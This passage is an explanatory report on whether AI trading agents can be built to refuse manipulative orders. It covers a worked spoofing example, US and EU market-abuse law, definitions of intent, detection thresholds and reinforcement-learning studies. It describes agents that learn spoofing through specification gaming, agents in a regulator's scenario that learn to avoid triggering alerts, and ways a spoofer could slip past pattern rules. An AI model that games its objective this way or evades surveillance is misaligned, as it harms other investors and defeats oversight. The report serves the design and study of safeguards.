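# Can AI Trading Agents Be Built to Refuse Manipulative Orders?

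## Manipulative orders and the places where an agent could refuse them

Market manipulation is conduct that gives other investors a false picture of a security's supply, demand or price. Spreading false news is one form. Much of the rest consists only of orders to buy and sell, many of which are now placed by computer programs. Some of these programs follow fixed rules, while a trading agent decides for itself when to place, change or cancel an order.

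In the more hopeful of two future scenarios in *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), the Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, describes AI trading agents that have built-in ethical constraints and "refuse to execute manipulative orders, removing the incentives for misconduct". Whether such agents can be built depends first on what a manipulative order looks like and who handles it before it reaches the market.

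### The order book, and one spoof in it

Stock exchanges match most trades through an order book, a list of unfilled buy and sell orders ranked by price and then by time of arrival. These are limit orders, which are orders to buy or sell at a stated price or better. The sender can cancel a limit order at any moment until someone trades against it. The highest buy price in the book is the best bid, and the lowest sell price is the best ask. Here is a small order book for an invented share, before and during a spoof.

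| Side and price | Shares before | Shares during the spoof |
|---|---|---|
| Sell at €10.04 | 500 | 500 |
| Sell at €10.03 | 400 | 1,400 |
| Sell at €10.02 (best ask) | 300 | 300 |
| Buy at €10.00 (best bid) | 300 | 300 |
| Buy at €9.99 | 400 | 10,400 |
| Buy at €9.98 | 500 | 500 |

A trader who wants 300 shares immediately pays €10.02 each, but one who wants 500 has to buy the other 200 at €10.03, so a large order moves the price against the trader who sends it. Traders also watch how many shares are waiting on each side. When far more are waiting on the buying side than on the selling side, the next price move tends to be upward, and many short-term strategies buy on that signal.

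Spoofing exploits the signal. It means placing orders one intends to cancel before execution, usually to give a false picture of supply or demand. Suppose a trader owns 1,000 of these shares and wants to sell them. An immediate sale would bring €10.00 for the first 300, €9.99 for the next 400 and €9.98 for the last 300, or €9,990 in all. The trader does this instead:

1. Place a genuine order to sell 1,000 shares at €10.03. It queues behind the 400 shares already there.
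2. Place an order to buy 10,000 shares at €9.99, with no wish to own them. Other people's bids for 700 shares stand in front of it, so it is fairly safe from execution for a moment.
3. Wait. The book had 1,200 shares on each side. It now has 11,200 on the buying side and 2,200 on the selling side, and other traders' programs take this for demand. They buy the 300 shares at €10.02, then the 400 at €10.03, then the trader's 1,000.
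4. Cancel the order for 10,000. The apparent demand vanishes and the price drifts back.

The trader has collected €10,030, which is €40 more than the immediate sale would have brought. The buyers of those 1,000 shares can resell them for about €10.00 each, a loss of €30. These sums are small, but the sequence can take less than a second, and a program can repeat it all day, swapping the buy and sell orders when it wants to buy cheaply. The trader does take some risk. If a large seller arrives between steps 2 and 4 and sells 3,000 shares, the trader ends up owning 2,300 more shares at €9.99.

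No single order in the sequence is enough to identify the spoof. A pension fund building up a holding might send the same bid for 10,000 shares at €9.99, and might cancel it too if the news changed. The bid is a spoof because the trader plans to cancel it, and the best outward sign of that plan is the sale on the other side of the book. A refusal at step 2 would still protect the buyers, but at that point the deception exists only in the trader's intentions. Anyone with the trader's full record can see the pattern after step 4, but the buyers have already paid by then.

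Wash trading and marking the close are two other forms of manipulation that recur in this report. In a wash trade, the same party is both buyer and seller, so the reported volume rises although nothing really changes hands. Marking the close means buying or selling in the last moments of a session to shift the closing price, which funds use to value their holdings.

### From the agent to the exchange

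An order passes through several hands, and each has a different part of the evidence.

The agent has its own orders, its current holdings and whatever market data its owner buys. It also has the objective or instruction behind the order, which no one who handles the order later receives. A built-in constraint, a limit on conduct that lies in the agent's training, instructions or choice of action, would apply at this stage.

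At a bank or trading firm, the order next goes through the firm's pre-trade controls, which are checks outside the agent that an order must pass before it reaches the book. The person or agent trading can override some of these checks, called soft blocks, but not the hard blocks. The firm has data on the orders of all its desks and agents on every venue where it trades, so it could notice that one of its agents is bidding for the shares that another is selling. The agents themselves might not have the data to see this.

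If the trader is not a member of the exchange, the order next goes to a broker. A broker can see all the orders its clients place through it, but if a client places the genuine sale through one broker and the false bid through another, each broker sees only half of the spoof. Agents cannot currently bypass this stage because, as the AFM points out, brokers and the venues' access controls stand between them and the market. The AFM worries, however, that growing autonomy could create a motive to set up unauthorised routes.

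The exchange can see every order on its own venue and which member submitted it. It cannot see orders on other venues, and most shares trade on several. A wash trade is also hard for the exchange to recognise if the two sides come through different members, because it would have to know that one person owns both accounts.

Private customers usually have no firm between them and the broker. The customer's agent connects to the broker through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI applications use outside services. At Robinhood, a large American retail broker, a connected agent can read the positions, balances and order history of all the customer's accounts but can trade in only one dedicated account, according to the company's *Agentic Trading overview*. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists the available tools, including separate ones for fetching quotes, placing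 orders and cancelling them. A spoof requires only placing and cancelling orders. Another tool simulates an order and returns pre-trade warnings. It would be a suitable place for a soft block against manipulation, but an agent could presumably skip it because placing the order is a separate call.

Interactive Brokers, which has many active traders among its clients, has put tighter limits on agents that trade without approval of each order. The broker's *AI That Understands Your Portfolio* describes a separate partition of the account, which the client funds with cash. The agent cannot trade on margin, sell short or trade penny stocks there, and the broker deliberately slows its orders. These limits are meant to contain the client's losses, but some would also hinder a spoofer: the false bid in the example needs €99,900 of cash behind it, and slow orders are harder to cancel in time. However,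 none of the limits involves checking whether an order is misleading. The broker also does not review the output of the AI platforms, though it may still monitor the resulting orders. Revoking an agent's access does not automatically cancel its pending orders.

A person could also review each order and refuse the manipulative ones. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* presents such approvals as the default for the broker's own agents. This suits a customer who trades a few times a week, but not fast trading. Adoni (2026), in *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent*, reports that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, has called human review unrealistic at the speed of agentic trading. The Bank is instead considering kill switches and circuit breakers, which stop trading altogether rather than screen individual orders.

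### Two kinds of agent

What "refuse" means depends on how the agent works. A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, and in trading the reward is mostly profit or low execution costs. Its actions are limited to placing buy or sell orders at a given price and size, and cancelling them. Nobody has to ask it to spoof. The AFM describes how such a program, while trying to sell, may discover that submitting buy orders prompts others to buy and so improves its selling price. The program has no notion that this is misleading. The AFM treats this as specification gaming, which means meeting the letter of an objective while defeating its purpose. FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokers, has similarly warned that badly tuned reward functions could push agents towards decisions that harm investors or markets, according to The Decoder's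 *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*. For an agent of this kind, refusal can only mean that it does not select certain actions, either because training has made them unrewarding or because its designers have made them unavailable.

A language-model agent is a large language model that reads text and data and calls tools, such as a broker's order system. Robinhood's agreement for customers who test its agent describes it as a model from an outside supplier plus tools that connect it to the broker's trading systems. Such an agent can refuse in the everyday sense, by declining when a customer asks in plain words for a manipulative trade. But the model can also manipulate the market without being asked, as a way to reach a profit target, and then there is no request to decline. The constraint against manipulation might be in the model's training, in the instructions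 that a broker or customer writes for it, or in the software around the tools.

A written instruction may not bind every model equally. Bloomberg's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* covers a contest, run in four versions, in which the start-up Nof1 gave eight leading models $10,000 each to trade American technology stocks for two weeks. Given the same prompt, xAI's Grok 4.20 placed 158 trades and Alibaba's Qwen placed 1,418. The contest did not test manipulation and was not academically rigorous, and newer models have since replaced most of the entrants. Still, a ninefold difference in how often the models traded is a reason for caution about rules that exist only as text in a prompt.

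The two kinds also differ in speed. Language models typically need seconds to read, reason and call a tool, while a small reinforcement-learning program can respond in a fraction of a millisecond, so the latter is better suited to rapid spoofing like that in the example. The distinction is not strict, however, because customers can have a language model build an automated strategy from a written prompt, as *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds*, a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by Hindustan Times, describes. If the result is a conventional program that then runs on its own, the model can refuse only when it writes the code.

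### How far deployment had gone by the end of 2026

Professional firms have used machine learning in their trading for years, but in April 2026 the AFM found that fully autonomous trading by AI agents was "not widespread" and that people typically still designed the approvals around it. In May, Bloomberg reported that large banks and hedge funds used language models to parse news and draft memos, but kept a human in the loop when real money was at stake. By late November, little seemed to have changed in the opinion of traders. In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, St. Clair (2026) found that they pointed to the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Traders have an interest in saying they are hard to replace, but their account agrees with the other two.

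Retail brokers have moved much faster. Robinhood opened its systems to customers' agents in late May, at first for shares only. By the time it reported its second-quarter results, the agents could also trade options and crypto, and there were nearly 100,000 agentic accounts (Robinhood, 2026). By the company's September summit there were more than 150,000, and the agents were using Robinhood's tools nearly 30 million times a day, according to finanzen.at's *Would You Let an AI Agent Trade Crypto for You?* (2026). That is about 200 calls per account a day, most of them presumably requests for data. The number of agentic accounts is roughly half a percent of the 28.7 million funded customers reported in Crypto Valley Journal's *Robinhood misses profit estimates after crypto slump* (2026). The share may well rise, because at the end of September Robinhood began offering agents inside its own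 app to millions of users, with a choice of OpenAI or Anthropic models (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*).

Interactive Brokers moved within months to make a safeguard optional. In June it assured clients that an AI's instructions "never become orders automatically". By late October it was introducing a mode in which they do, for clients who have first approved at least ten AI-prepared trades of $100 or more over two weeks. The American chief executive of Moomoo, another retail platform, estimated that agents could execute some 20% of the firm's trading volume by the end of the year, according to Hindustan Times, though this is a forecast by an interested party.

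The agents that private customers can now connect to a broker are mostly language models trading modest sums. Adoni counted ten major brokers and platforms that had opened to agents through MCP, and nine of them allowed Anthropic's Claude. Because so few models serve so many accounts, a constraint that one developer trains into one model, or a flaw in that constraint, could affect a large part of this market.

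### The AFM's scenario and its four claims

The AFM's scenario with refusing agents is a thought experiment about markets ten years from now. In it, agents handle every stage of a trade, flag anomalies, coordinate to prevent harmful patterns and audit one another in real time. Supervisors connect directly to the market and no longer look for abuse after the fact. The AFM also describes a dystopia in which agents learn which sequences of actions move prices profitably and which behaviour sets off alerts, then avoid triggering alerts. It says neither extreme is realistic and expects something in between. The four claims in its sentence about refusal are still worth examining separately, because each could be true or false regardless of the others.

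One is that somebody can specify the rule. For the invented share, the rule would have to stop the spoofer's bid for 10,000 shares and allow the pension fund's identical bid, using only information available at the time of the decision.

Another assumption is that developers can make an agent follow the rule even when breaking it would earn more. The AFM itself doubts this. It warns that harmful behaviour may survive even when designers write integrity constraints into the objective, and that later training can weaken the protection. It therefore advises supervisors not to rely on built-in constraints alone.

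The scenario also requires that outsiders can check whether the agent complies. A broker, exchange or regulator would need a reason to trust an agent that it did not build and that may have changed since its last test.

The final claim, that the incentive for misconduct disappears, does not follow from the other three. An agent that refuses to spoof leaves the €40 in the example available to anyone who trades by hand or with a different agent, and the AFM itself expects well-governed systems to trade alongside opaque ones. The incentive would disappear only if refusal were nearly universal, or if some other point on the order's path stopped manipulative orders from unconstrained agents.

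## Turning the legal ban on manipulation into a rule a machine can apply

A rule for trading agents has to distinguish a spoofer's bid from an identical bid by a pension fund. Under the American clause on spoofing, the difference is the trader's intent, while under the European regulation it is mostly how the order affects other people's view of the market.

### The American clause: an intent to cancel

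The Commodity Exchange Act governs American trading in futures and swaps, contracts whose value depends on a later price or interest rate. Separate securities laws cover shares. In 2010 Congress added a paragraph on disruptive trading, 7 U.S.C. 6c(a)(5), which bans spoofing and defines it as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) enforces the act and explains how it reads the paragraph in *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013).

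On that reading, a trader who sends orders recklessly, negligently or by accident is not spoofing. Recklessness here means carelessness so extreme that it is hard to believe the trader was unaware of it. Cancelling as part of a good-faith attempt to trade is not spoofing either, for instance when a trader withdraws the rest of an order after part of it has been filled. But a partial fill does not automatically rule out spoofing, and a single instance is enough if the intent is there.

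During the consultation, some firms asked the CFTC to require an intent to mislead as well. It declined, because the statute contains no such requirement. A trader who places an order planning to cancel it therefore breaks the ban, even without the usual motive of creating a false picture of demand. This keeps the ban short, but some ordinary trading comes close to breaking it. The Futures Industry Association pointed out that traders sometimes order more than they need, to be sure of covering a delivery or a hedge, and then cancel the excess. Read literally, the ban covers these traders, because they intend from the start to cancel part of the order. The CFTC replied that it will consider the market context, the trader's pattern of orders and fills, and other relevant circumstances. An agent has to make that judgment before it sends the order, whereas an investigator can make it months later.

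The same paragraph also bans buying above the lowest price on offer or selling below the highest bid, a rule that a program could apply almost as written. In its 2011 proposal, the CFTC treated this as an offence whatever the trader's intent. If the invented share were a future, someone who paid €10.04 while another trader was offering at €10.02 would break the rule, and software could detect this by comparing the two prices. On many venues this can't happen, because the matching software gives every buyer the best price. A further ban covers trading that disturbs the closing period, and a trader can break it through recklessness, without intent.

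Defendants have argued that the spoofing clause is too vague to enforce. Thompson Coburn's *Was that trader really 'spoofing'?* (2016) reports that neither the courts nor the CFTC had accepted these arguments. The law firm suggested that defendants would do better to contest what "the intent to cancel" means, particularly when the orders come from an algorithm.

### The European test: false or misleading signals

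The main EU law is the Market Abuse Regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014* (2014), which covers both shares and derivatives. Under Article 12, a person manipulates the market by placing an order that gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, or that holds a price at an abnormal or artificial level. Neither test mentions the trader's intent. The article includes orders and cancellations by algorithmic strategies, for example when they make genuine orders harder to identify. It also covers trading at the open or close that is likely to mislead people who act on those prices.

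The article does include a mental element for spreading false information, which is manipulation only if the person knew, or ought to have known, that the information was false. Traders also have a defence for misleading orders if they can show both that they had legitimate reasons and that the orders conformed with an accepted market practice. National authorities establish these practices. According to the consolidated text on EUR-Lex (2024), the EU's legal database, a practice accepted in one market does not count in another until the authority there accepts it too. A rule for an agent that trades in several countries would therefore need a separate list of exceptions for each country.

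Annex I of the regulation lists indicators that market participants and authorities must take into account. Several match the forms of manipulation described earlier:

- For spoofing, the indicator is the extent to which orders change the best prices or the visible order book and disappear before execution.
- For wash trades, it is whether the transactions leave the beneficial owner unchanged.
- For marking the close, it is the extent to which trading happens around the time when someone calculates a reference price or valuation, and shifts that price.

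Other indicators concern orders that make up a large part of the day's volume, quick reversals of position, and bursts of trading after which the price returns to where it was. None has a numerical threshold, and under the annex they do not necessarily amount to manipulation in themselves. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/522* (2016) adds examples of practices, which go beyond spoofing. One is the "ping order", a small order that a trader sends to discover hidden large ones. A program that looked only for outsized bids would not detect it. The Commission notes that its examples are not manipulation per se either.

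The contrast with American law is smaller than it first appears. The spoofer's bid gives a false signal only because the spoofer does not want the shares. The pension fund's bid signals real demand, however far it moves the price, so anyone applying the effect test to a resting order still has to know whether the order is genuine. Some of the Commission's examples also refer to purpose, such as trades made mainly to avoid the bad consequences of a price change. And because Article 15 bans attempts, a spoof that deceives nobody can still break the law, but a rule based only on effects would miss it.

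### Evidence of intent in two court cases

Courts cannot observe a trader's intent, so they infer it. Michael Coscia's trading in 2011 led to the first cases under the American clause. In July 2013 the CFTC ordered Coscia and his firm, Panther Energy Trading, to pay $2.8 million in penalties and surrendered profits, according to Mondaq's *CFTC Update Commodity Futures Trading Commission Assesses Penalty in First Spoofing Case*. A criminal conviction followed, and a federal appeals court upheld it in 2017 in United States v. Coscia.

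Coscia's software placed a small order on one side of the book and large orders on the other, much like the spoofer in the invented share example. According to the appeal opinion, it cancelled the large orders once some milliseconds had passed, someone had filled part of a large order, or the small order had traded in full. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, other traders filled about 36% of his small orders but only 0.08% of his large ones. The programmer testified that the software was meant to avoid fills on the large orders. The partial-fill trigger seems to me the most telling detail, because a buyer who wants 10,000 shares and gets the first 200 has no obvious reason to cancel the rest.

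In CFTC v. Wilson, by contrast, the defendants won. In 2011 the trading firm DRW, founded by Donald Wilson, repeatedly bid for an interest-rate future during the period in which the exchange set its daily settlement price. Because the future rarely traded, the exchange relied on such bids to set the price. DRW's bids therefore raised the settlement price, and the firm held a position that gained from the rise. The CFTC sued under the act's older ban on price manipulation. In 2018 a federal judge in New York found that DRW believed the contract was worth more than the settlement price and was willing to trade at the prices it bid, and that the CFTC had not shown the resulting price to be artificial.

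An automatic rule based on effect would probably have blocked DRW's bids, because they came at a sensitive time, moved a price and benefited the firm. A program could easily compute Coscia's fill rates, but those rates summarize thousands of orders, and an agent about to send its first large bid has no such record.

### Reading an agent's plan

A constraint based on intent would block an order if the agent plans to cancel it, which requires a definition of intent that applies to software. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, draws one from criminal law. He notes that for some offences, including spoofing, intent is part of the prohibited act itself, so without such a definition it is unclear whether an algorithm can commit the act.

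In Ashton's definition, an agent directly intends a result of its action if it could have acted differently, can observe or infer the result, estimates that the action can cause it, and aims at it explicitly or implicitly. The aim is implicit if the agent had an alternative that it expected to be less likely to produce the result. The agent also intends any intermediate step necessary for its goal. The spoofer of the invented share clearly meets these conditions. The spoofer's goal is to sell 1,000 shares at €10.03, and the appearance of demand is a necessary step.

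Unfortunately, the pension fund may meet them as well. It knows that a bid for 10,000 shares will probably push the price up, and that a smaller bid would push it up less. Taken literally, the clause on implicit aims then counts the price rise as intended. Ashton asks whether the clause is too strong, and defends it as a description of what courts do when they cannot directly observe what a defendant was thinking. He accepts that a designer would have to balance it against the agent's task, since a perfectly safe driverless car might never leave the garage. In a market where every large order foreseeably moves the price, the clause would also stop the pension fund from placing its order.

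The cancellation raises a further problem, because it lies in the future when the agent places the bid. Ashton calls an intention of this sort ulterior. The agent must already be committed to acting in a certain way if some foreseeable situation arises. But almost every limit order comes with such a commitment, since a sensible trader will withdraw a bid if bad news breaks. What distinguishes the spoofer is that the plan to cancel covers nearly every situation in which a seller might accept the bid. One could express this as a probability:

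*q* = P(the agent cancels the bid | a seller is about to accept it at the stated price)

The spoofer's *q* is close to 1, and the pension fund's is close to 0. Market makers, firms that offer to buy and sell at the same time and earn the difference, fall in between. They often cancel a bid when they expect the price to drop, which is also when sellers are most likely to arrive. So the specification would still need a cut-off, and choosing one would mean judging which trading to tolerate.

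Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a test that handles the pension fund better. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would lose its reason to act once another action was guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and she would not bother if they were certain to grow anyway. If the buyers of the invented share were certain to come up to €10.03 without the false bid, the spoofer would have no reason to place it, so the spoofer intended the price rise. The pension fund would still place its bid because it wants the shares, so for the fund the price rise is a side effect.

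Ward and colleagues' definition excludes side effects, even those the agent knows will happen. Criminal law is often stricter. Someone who blows up an aircraft for the insurance money also legally intends the passengers' deaths, because those deaths are practically certain if the plan succeeds. Ashton includes this "oblique" intent among his definitions. His companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), gives a formal version that does not require knowing the agent's utility function (what it is trying to maximise), which would be useful for a proprietary agent. For market orders, though, oblique intent brings back the problem of the pension fund, which may be almost sure that its bid will raise the price. The rule would have to define the forbidden side effect as a false signal, not just a price change.

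Whether anyone can read the plan depends on how the agent works. In a program with fixed rules, the code states the conditions for cancelling, as Coscia's did. Reinforcement learning often produces no such explicit conditions. Many agents trained this way are "model-free", which means they learn how rewarding each action tends to be in each situation without predicting what the action will cause. Ashton points out that such an agent may never have formed the forecast his definition requires. A tester can still estimate *q* without access to the agent's internals if its training has ended and its behaviour no longer changes. The tester can put the agent in a simulated market, send a seller towards its bid many times and count the cancellations.

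Ward and colleagues also offer a version of their definition based only on behaviour, and they apply it to reinforcement-learning agents and language models. It agrees with the version based on the agent's beliefs only if the agent is "robustly optimal", meaning that it adapts well when circumstances change. A trading agent that has never encountered a guaranteed price rise might keep placing the false bid out of habit when tested with one, so it would wrongly pass the test. Language-model agents often write out a plan before they act. That text is easier to inspect than a table of learned values, but it may be incomplete.

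An agent could work around even a perfect definition of intent. Ashton suggests that an algorithm might misjudge the likelihood of a bad result in a way that suits it, or leave itself only one possible action so that it had no choice. For now, tests of intent look more useful for examining an agent before its release than for checking each of its orders.

### A pattern rule with three thresholds

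The alternative is to ignore the plan and describe the conduct. Here is a simple pattern rule for the invented share. It flags a cancelled order as a spoof if all of the following are true:

1. The cancelled order was at least five times as large as an order of the same agent that traded on the opposite side while the large order was in the book.
2. The agent cancelled the large order within two seconds of placing it.
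3. The cancellation came no more than half a second after the opposite-side trade.

The first of three traders is the spoofer from the earlier example, who sells 1,000 shares at €10.03 with the help of a false bid for 10,000 at €9.99.

An honest market maker sold 6,000 shares earlier in the day and wants to buy them back, so it bids for 6,000 at €9.99 and offers only 1,000 at €10.03. When somebody buys the 1,000, its program treats this as a sign that the price is rising. The program immediately cancels the old bid and places a new one at €10.00.

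The patient spoofer follows the same plan as the spoofer but leaves the false bid in the book for three seconds after the sale.

| | Threshold | Spoofer | Market maker | Patient spoofer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of cancelled order relative to the opposite-side trade | at least 5 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Time from placing to cancelling | at most 2 s | 0.7 s | 1.2 s | 3.6 s |
| Time from opposite-side trade to cancelling | at most 0.5 s | 0.1 s | 0.05 s | 3.0 s |
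| Result | | flagged | flagged (false alarm) | not flagged (miss) |

Raising the two time limits to five and four seconds would catch the patient spoofer, but it would also flag more market makers, and the spoofer could respond by waiting six seconds. While the spoofer waits, though, the false bid stays exposed as the price drifts back. If a seller fills the whole bid, a further fall of one cent costs the spoofer €100, against the €40 that the spoof earned. The rule therefore makes spoofing riskier even when it fails to detect it.

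An exception for agents that bid again at an equal or better price would cover the market maker, but a spoofer could qualify for it by replacing the false bid once and cancelling the replacement a little later. A spoofer could also evade the rule as written by splitting the false bid into ten orders of 1,000 shares, because each would be no larger than the sale. The rule should therefore add up all the agent's orders on one side of the book. This fits the CFTC's example of multiple bids that create a false appearance of depth.

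Ward and colleagues' test would, in theory, classify all three traders correctly. Even if the sale of its 1,000 shares were guaranteed, the market maker would still want to buy 6,000, while neither spoofer would still want the bid. Fill rates would also help distinguish them, because over a few weeks sellers would accept a fair number of the market maker's large bids and hardly any of the spoofers'.

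Software can't tell whether all three conditions are met until the agent cancels its bid, which is too late to protect the buyers. It could refuse the cancellation and force the spoofer to honor the bid, but the honest market maker would also be stuck with its old bid, possibly in a falling market. An earlier check could refuse any bid more than five times as large as the same agent's sell offers. This would stop both spoofers before they misled anyone, and it would let the pension fund through because the fund is not selling. But it would also stop the market maker whenever it wanted to buy much more than it was selling, whether or not it later cancelled.

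The wording of the first condition, that the opposite-side trade must happen while the large order is in the book, is more important than it may seem. Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, gives two sequences made up of the same eight actions, where a "bid" is a limit order slightly below the best bid and the purchases and sales happen immediately:

| | Sequence |
|---|---|
| Spoofing | buy, bid, bid, bid, sell, cancel, cancel, cancel |
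| Not spoofing | bid, cancel, sell, bid, bid, buy, cancel, cancel |

Both sequences have one purchase, one sale, three bids and three cancellations, so a rule that only counted actions or measured the share of cancelled orders could not distinguish them. In the spoofing sequence, the agent sells while its three bids are making demand look strong. In the other, it has no bids in the book when it sells. Its later bids are in the book when it buys, so any effect they had on the price would make the purchase more expensive.

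Byrd writes that spoofing has examples but "no programmable definition", and so trained a detector on labelled sequences. This is right in the sense that no set of thresholds will match the legal offence, but it may be too pessimistic if it means that nobody can write a useful rule, since the one above is easy to program.

### Measuring the effect on prices

A rule based on effect would ban orders that lead other people to trade at a wrong price. An agent can estimate how far the price is likely to move with and without an order. But it can't tell from that estimate which movements are misleading, because the pension fund's bid moves the price as much as the spoofer's. Speed is another obstacle. CME, which runs the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, told the CFTC that it was impractical to expect traders to analyse market conditions before every order when orders arrive within milliseconds of each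 other. The CFTC still recommends that traders assess conditions before they bid.

Rules based on an order's effect work better where the harm does not depend on a hidden plan. Software with ownership records for both accounts can refuse a wash trade, whatever the reason for it. To guard against marking the close, a designer could cap the agent's share of trading in the last minutes of the session. The cap would sometimes block a fund that had a good reason to trade then, but the fund could start earlier.

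An effect rule also applies to an agent that never intended anything. Byrd suggests that a learning agent that discovers spoofing by accident might not violate the American clause, because the CFTC excludes reckless conduct. The wording of the European test leaves less room for this argument, since an order can mislead regardless of how the agent came to send it. A design constraint that forbids only intentional spoofing may therefore not cover the agents most likely to spoof without being told to.

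### What a usable specification contains

The specification should first list the conduct it covers. For an agent that trades shares, spoofing, wash trades and marking the close would be a reasonable start. The list should also include attempts, so that the agent does not treat a failed spoof as harmless. The specification should name what it leaves out, such as ping orders, because the European indicators are open-ended and any finite list will be narrower than the law, so an agent that follows the specification perfectly could still commit market abuse.

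Each rule needs different data. The three-threshold rule needs the time, side, size and outcome of every order, for all accounts under the same control. Public market data is not enough because it is anonymous and, as Byrd notes, nobody can use it to link two orders to the same trader. The rule against wash trades needs the names of the beneficial owners, which a broker usually has but an agent may not. An intent rule needs a record of the agent's plans, which most systems do not currently keep. Before sending each large order, the agent could log the conditions under which it would cancel. If the agent were spoofing, an accurate log would list a completed trade on the other side as one of those conditions, and a false log would soon fail to match the agent's actual cancellations. The log would not prove intent, but it would provide evidence from before the trade, which Coscia's prosecutors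 had to reconstruct from software and testimony.

Firms need to decide in advance how the agent will handle doubtful cases, since it cannot consider all the facts and circumstances as the CFTC does. A wash trade between two accounts with the same owner is clear enough for a hard block. For the market maker's lopsided quotes, a soft block or a smaller order would do less damage. The system should generally allow cancellations even when they look suspicious and restrict the agent's next orders instead, because a firm that cannot withdraw a bid may suffer large losses. Firms also have to keep the evidence, including a record of each refusal, because without it they would find it harder to report suspicious orders. Article 16 of the European regulation, as given on EUR-Lex, requires anyone who professionally arranges or executes trades to report an order to the authorities if they reasonably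 suspect that it could be actual or attempted manipulation.

Finally, the specification should identify who may change it. The European Commission can refine the legal indicators to take account of technical developments, and national authorities must review their accepted market practices at least every two years, but nobody has a comparable responsibility for the numerical thresholds. The choice between two seconds and five determines which honest firms the rule obstructs and how long a spoofer has to wait, and a trading desk that loses money on false alarms will want the smaller figure. Someone whose profits don't depend on the thresholds should therefore set them, and the agent should be unable to edit them. Each change should also be dated. Ashton requires a judgement of intent to refer to the moment of the act, and similarly an investigator who looks at an order from March needs the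 versions of the rule and the agent that were running then.

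## Training a reinforcement-learning trader not to manipulate

A specification affects a reinforcement-learning agent only if a designer builds it into the agent's reward, the actions it may take, or the way it chooses among them. Otherwise, the agent learns whatever earns the most, which in some markets includes spoofing.

### Why a profit-seeking learner can arrive at spoofing

Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015) used reinforcement learning to model spoofing and pinging in *Learning Unfair Trading*. But Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) point out in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* that the agent could choose the manipulative actions from the start, and all it learned was when they were profitable.

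In the November 2023 working paper *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas asked whether a trading algorithm would combine ordinary actions into a spoof. The algorithm acts as a market maker and chooses an action at regular intervals, such as every five seconds. It can place a small or a large limit order on either side of the order book, trade one share immediately, or do nothing. Any limit order that has not traded disappears before the next decision. The reward is the change in the market maker's wealth minus a penalty of α*q*², where *q* is the number of shares it holds or owes and α is its aversion to holding them. Cartea and colleagues count a spoof when the algorithm places a large order on one side and, at the next step, an order on the other.

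The sequence can be profitable because the balance of the order book affects how quickly orders trade. Here, the book counts as buy-heavy when more than twice as many shares are waiting at the best bid as at the best ask, and sell-heavy in the opposite case. In Nasdaq data from April 2023, a sell order for Cisco shares had a 17.7% chance of trading within five seconds when the book was buy-heavy, compared with 6.7% when it was sell-heavy.

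Suppose the market maker wants to sell one Cisco share and the book is sell-heavy. If the book stays sell-heavy, placing two small sell orders in a row gives about a 13% chance of selling the share. The market maker could instead place a large buy order for the first five seconds, which in the model always makes the book buy-heavy. A sell order in the next five seconds then has a 17.7% chance of being filled. However, 18.5% of the time someone sells to the large buy order first, leaving the market maker with an extra share.

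Cartea and colleagues prove that spoofing is optimal for some values of α if the fill probabilities satisfy a few inequalities. An order must be more likely to fill the more the book is weighted toward the opposite side. A sell order must also be more likely to fill than a buy order in a buy-heavy book, and the reverse must hold in a sell-heavy book. They checked six large stocks at intervals of half a second, one second and five seconds, and the inequalities held in every case.

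The proof concerns the best possible strategy, which a learner with little data may not find. The algorithm is also given a suspicious type of order from the start, a large one that always disappears after one step, so it only has to discover the sequence. The large order also has to tip the book fairly reliably. For most of the stocks, the result holds with a failure rate of up to 20 to 50%, depending on the stock, but for Cisco and Intel the limit is only 4 to 20%.

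The algorithm will not learn to spoof if α is large enough, because a fill on the large order would then incur too large a penalty. A strong penalty on holdings could therefore prevent spoofing without anyone having to define it. But a market maker has to hold some shares, and Cartea and colleagues note that in practice α must be several orders of magnitude smaller than the gap between the best bid and the best ask, or the market maker will have no incentive to make markets.

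In an example that Cartea and colleagues give with Amazon's data, spoofing was optimal only when the market maker hoped its large buy order would be filled, because it could then quickly resell the share in an order book that the order had tilted toward buyers. A designer who bans only orders that the agent intends to cancel could therefore miss this kind of spoofing. Cartea and colleagues consider the American definition of spoofing limited for the same reason.

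### Manipulation without false orders

Tsaknaki and colleagues' agent has no limit orders to cancel. In each of 21 periods it chooses only how much to buy or sell, and it must finish with no shares. It can still profit from moving the price, because in the simulated market a large trade has less lasting effect than the same quantity traded in small pieces. Trading *v* shares in one period moves the price by θ*v*^0.1, where θ is a constant. Buying one share in each of ten periods raises the price by a total of 10θ, while selling all ten shares in one period lowers it by only about 1.3θ. The agent can therefore profit by buying slowly and selling quickly, if the gain exceeds the immediate costs of trading.

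When prices were moderately volatile, the agent found profitable schedules from a small sample, without knowing the formula. It found none in very volatile markets, and in calm markets a conventional method that estimated the formula did better. The simulated market contains the opportunity by design, so the experiment does not show how often one arises in real markets.

The profit from manipulation may also come from outside the market the agent trades in. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) simulates a trader that gains when a benchmark, a published price on which other contracts depend, moves in its favor. It tests both very simple strategies and strategies learned through deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks. The manipulator did worse in the market itself but gained significantly more from the benchmark, at the expense of whoever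 held the opposite position. *The Coming Failure of Manipulation Law?* (Barr, Rauterberg, Shearer and Wellman) makes a legal argument and also simulates an agent with a portfolio tied to a benchmark. A constraint that reduces the reward for suspicious trading profits would do little to deter such an agent, because it makes its money from the benchmark rather than from its trades.

### Byrd's simulated market and spoofing detector

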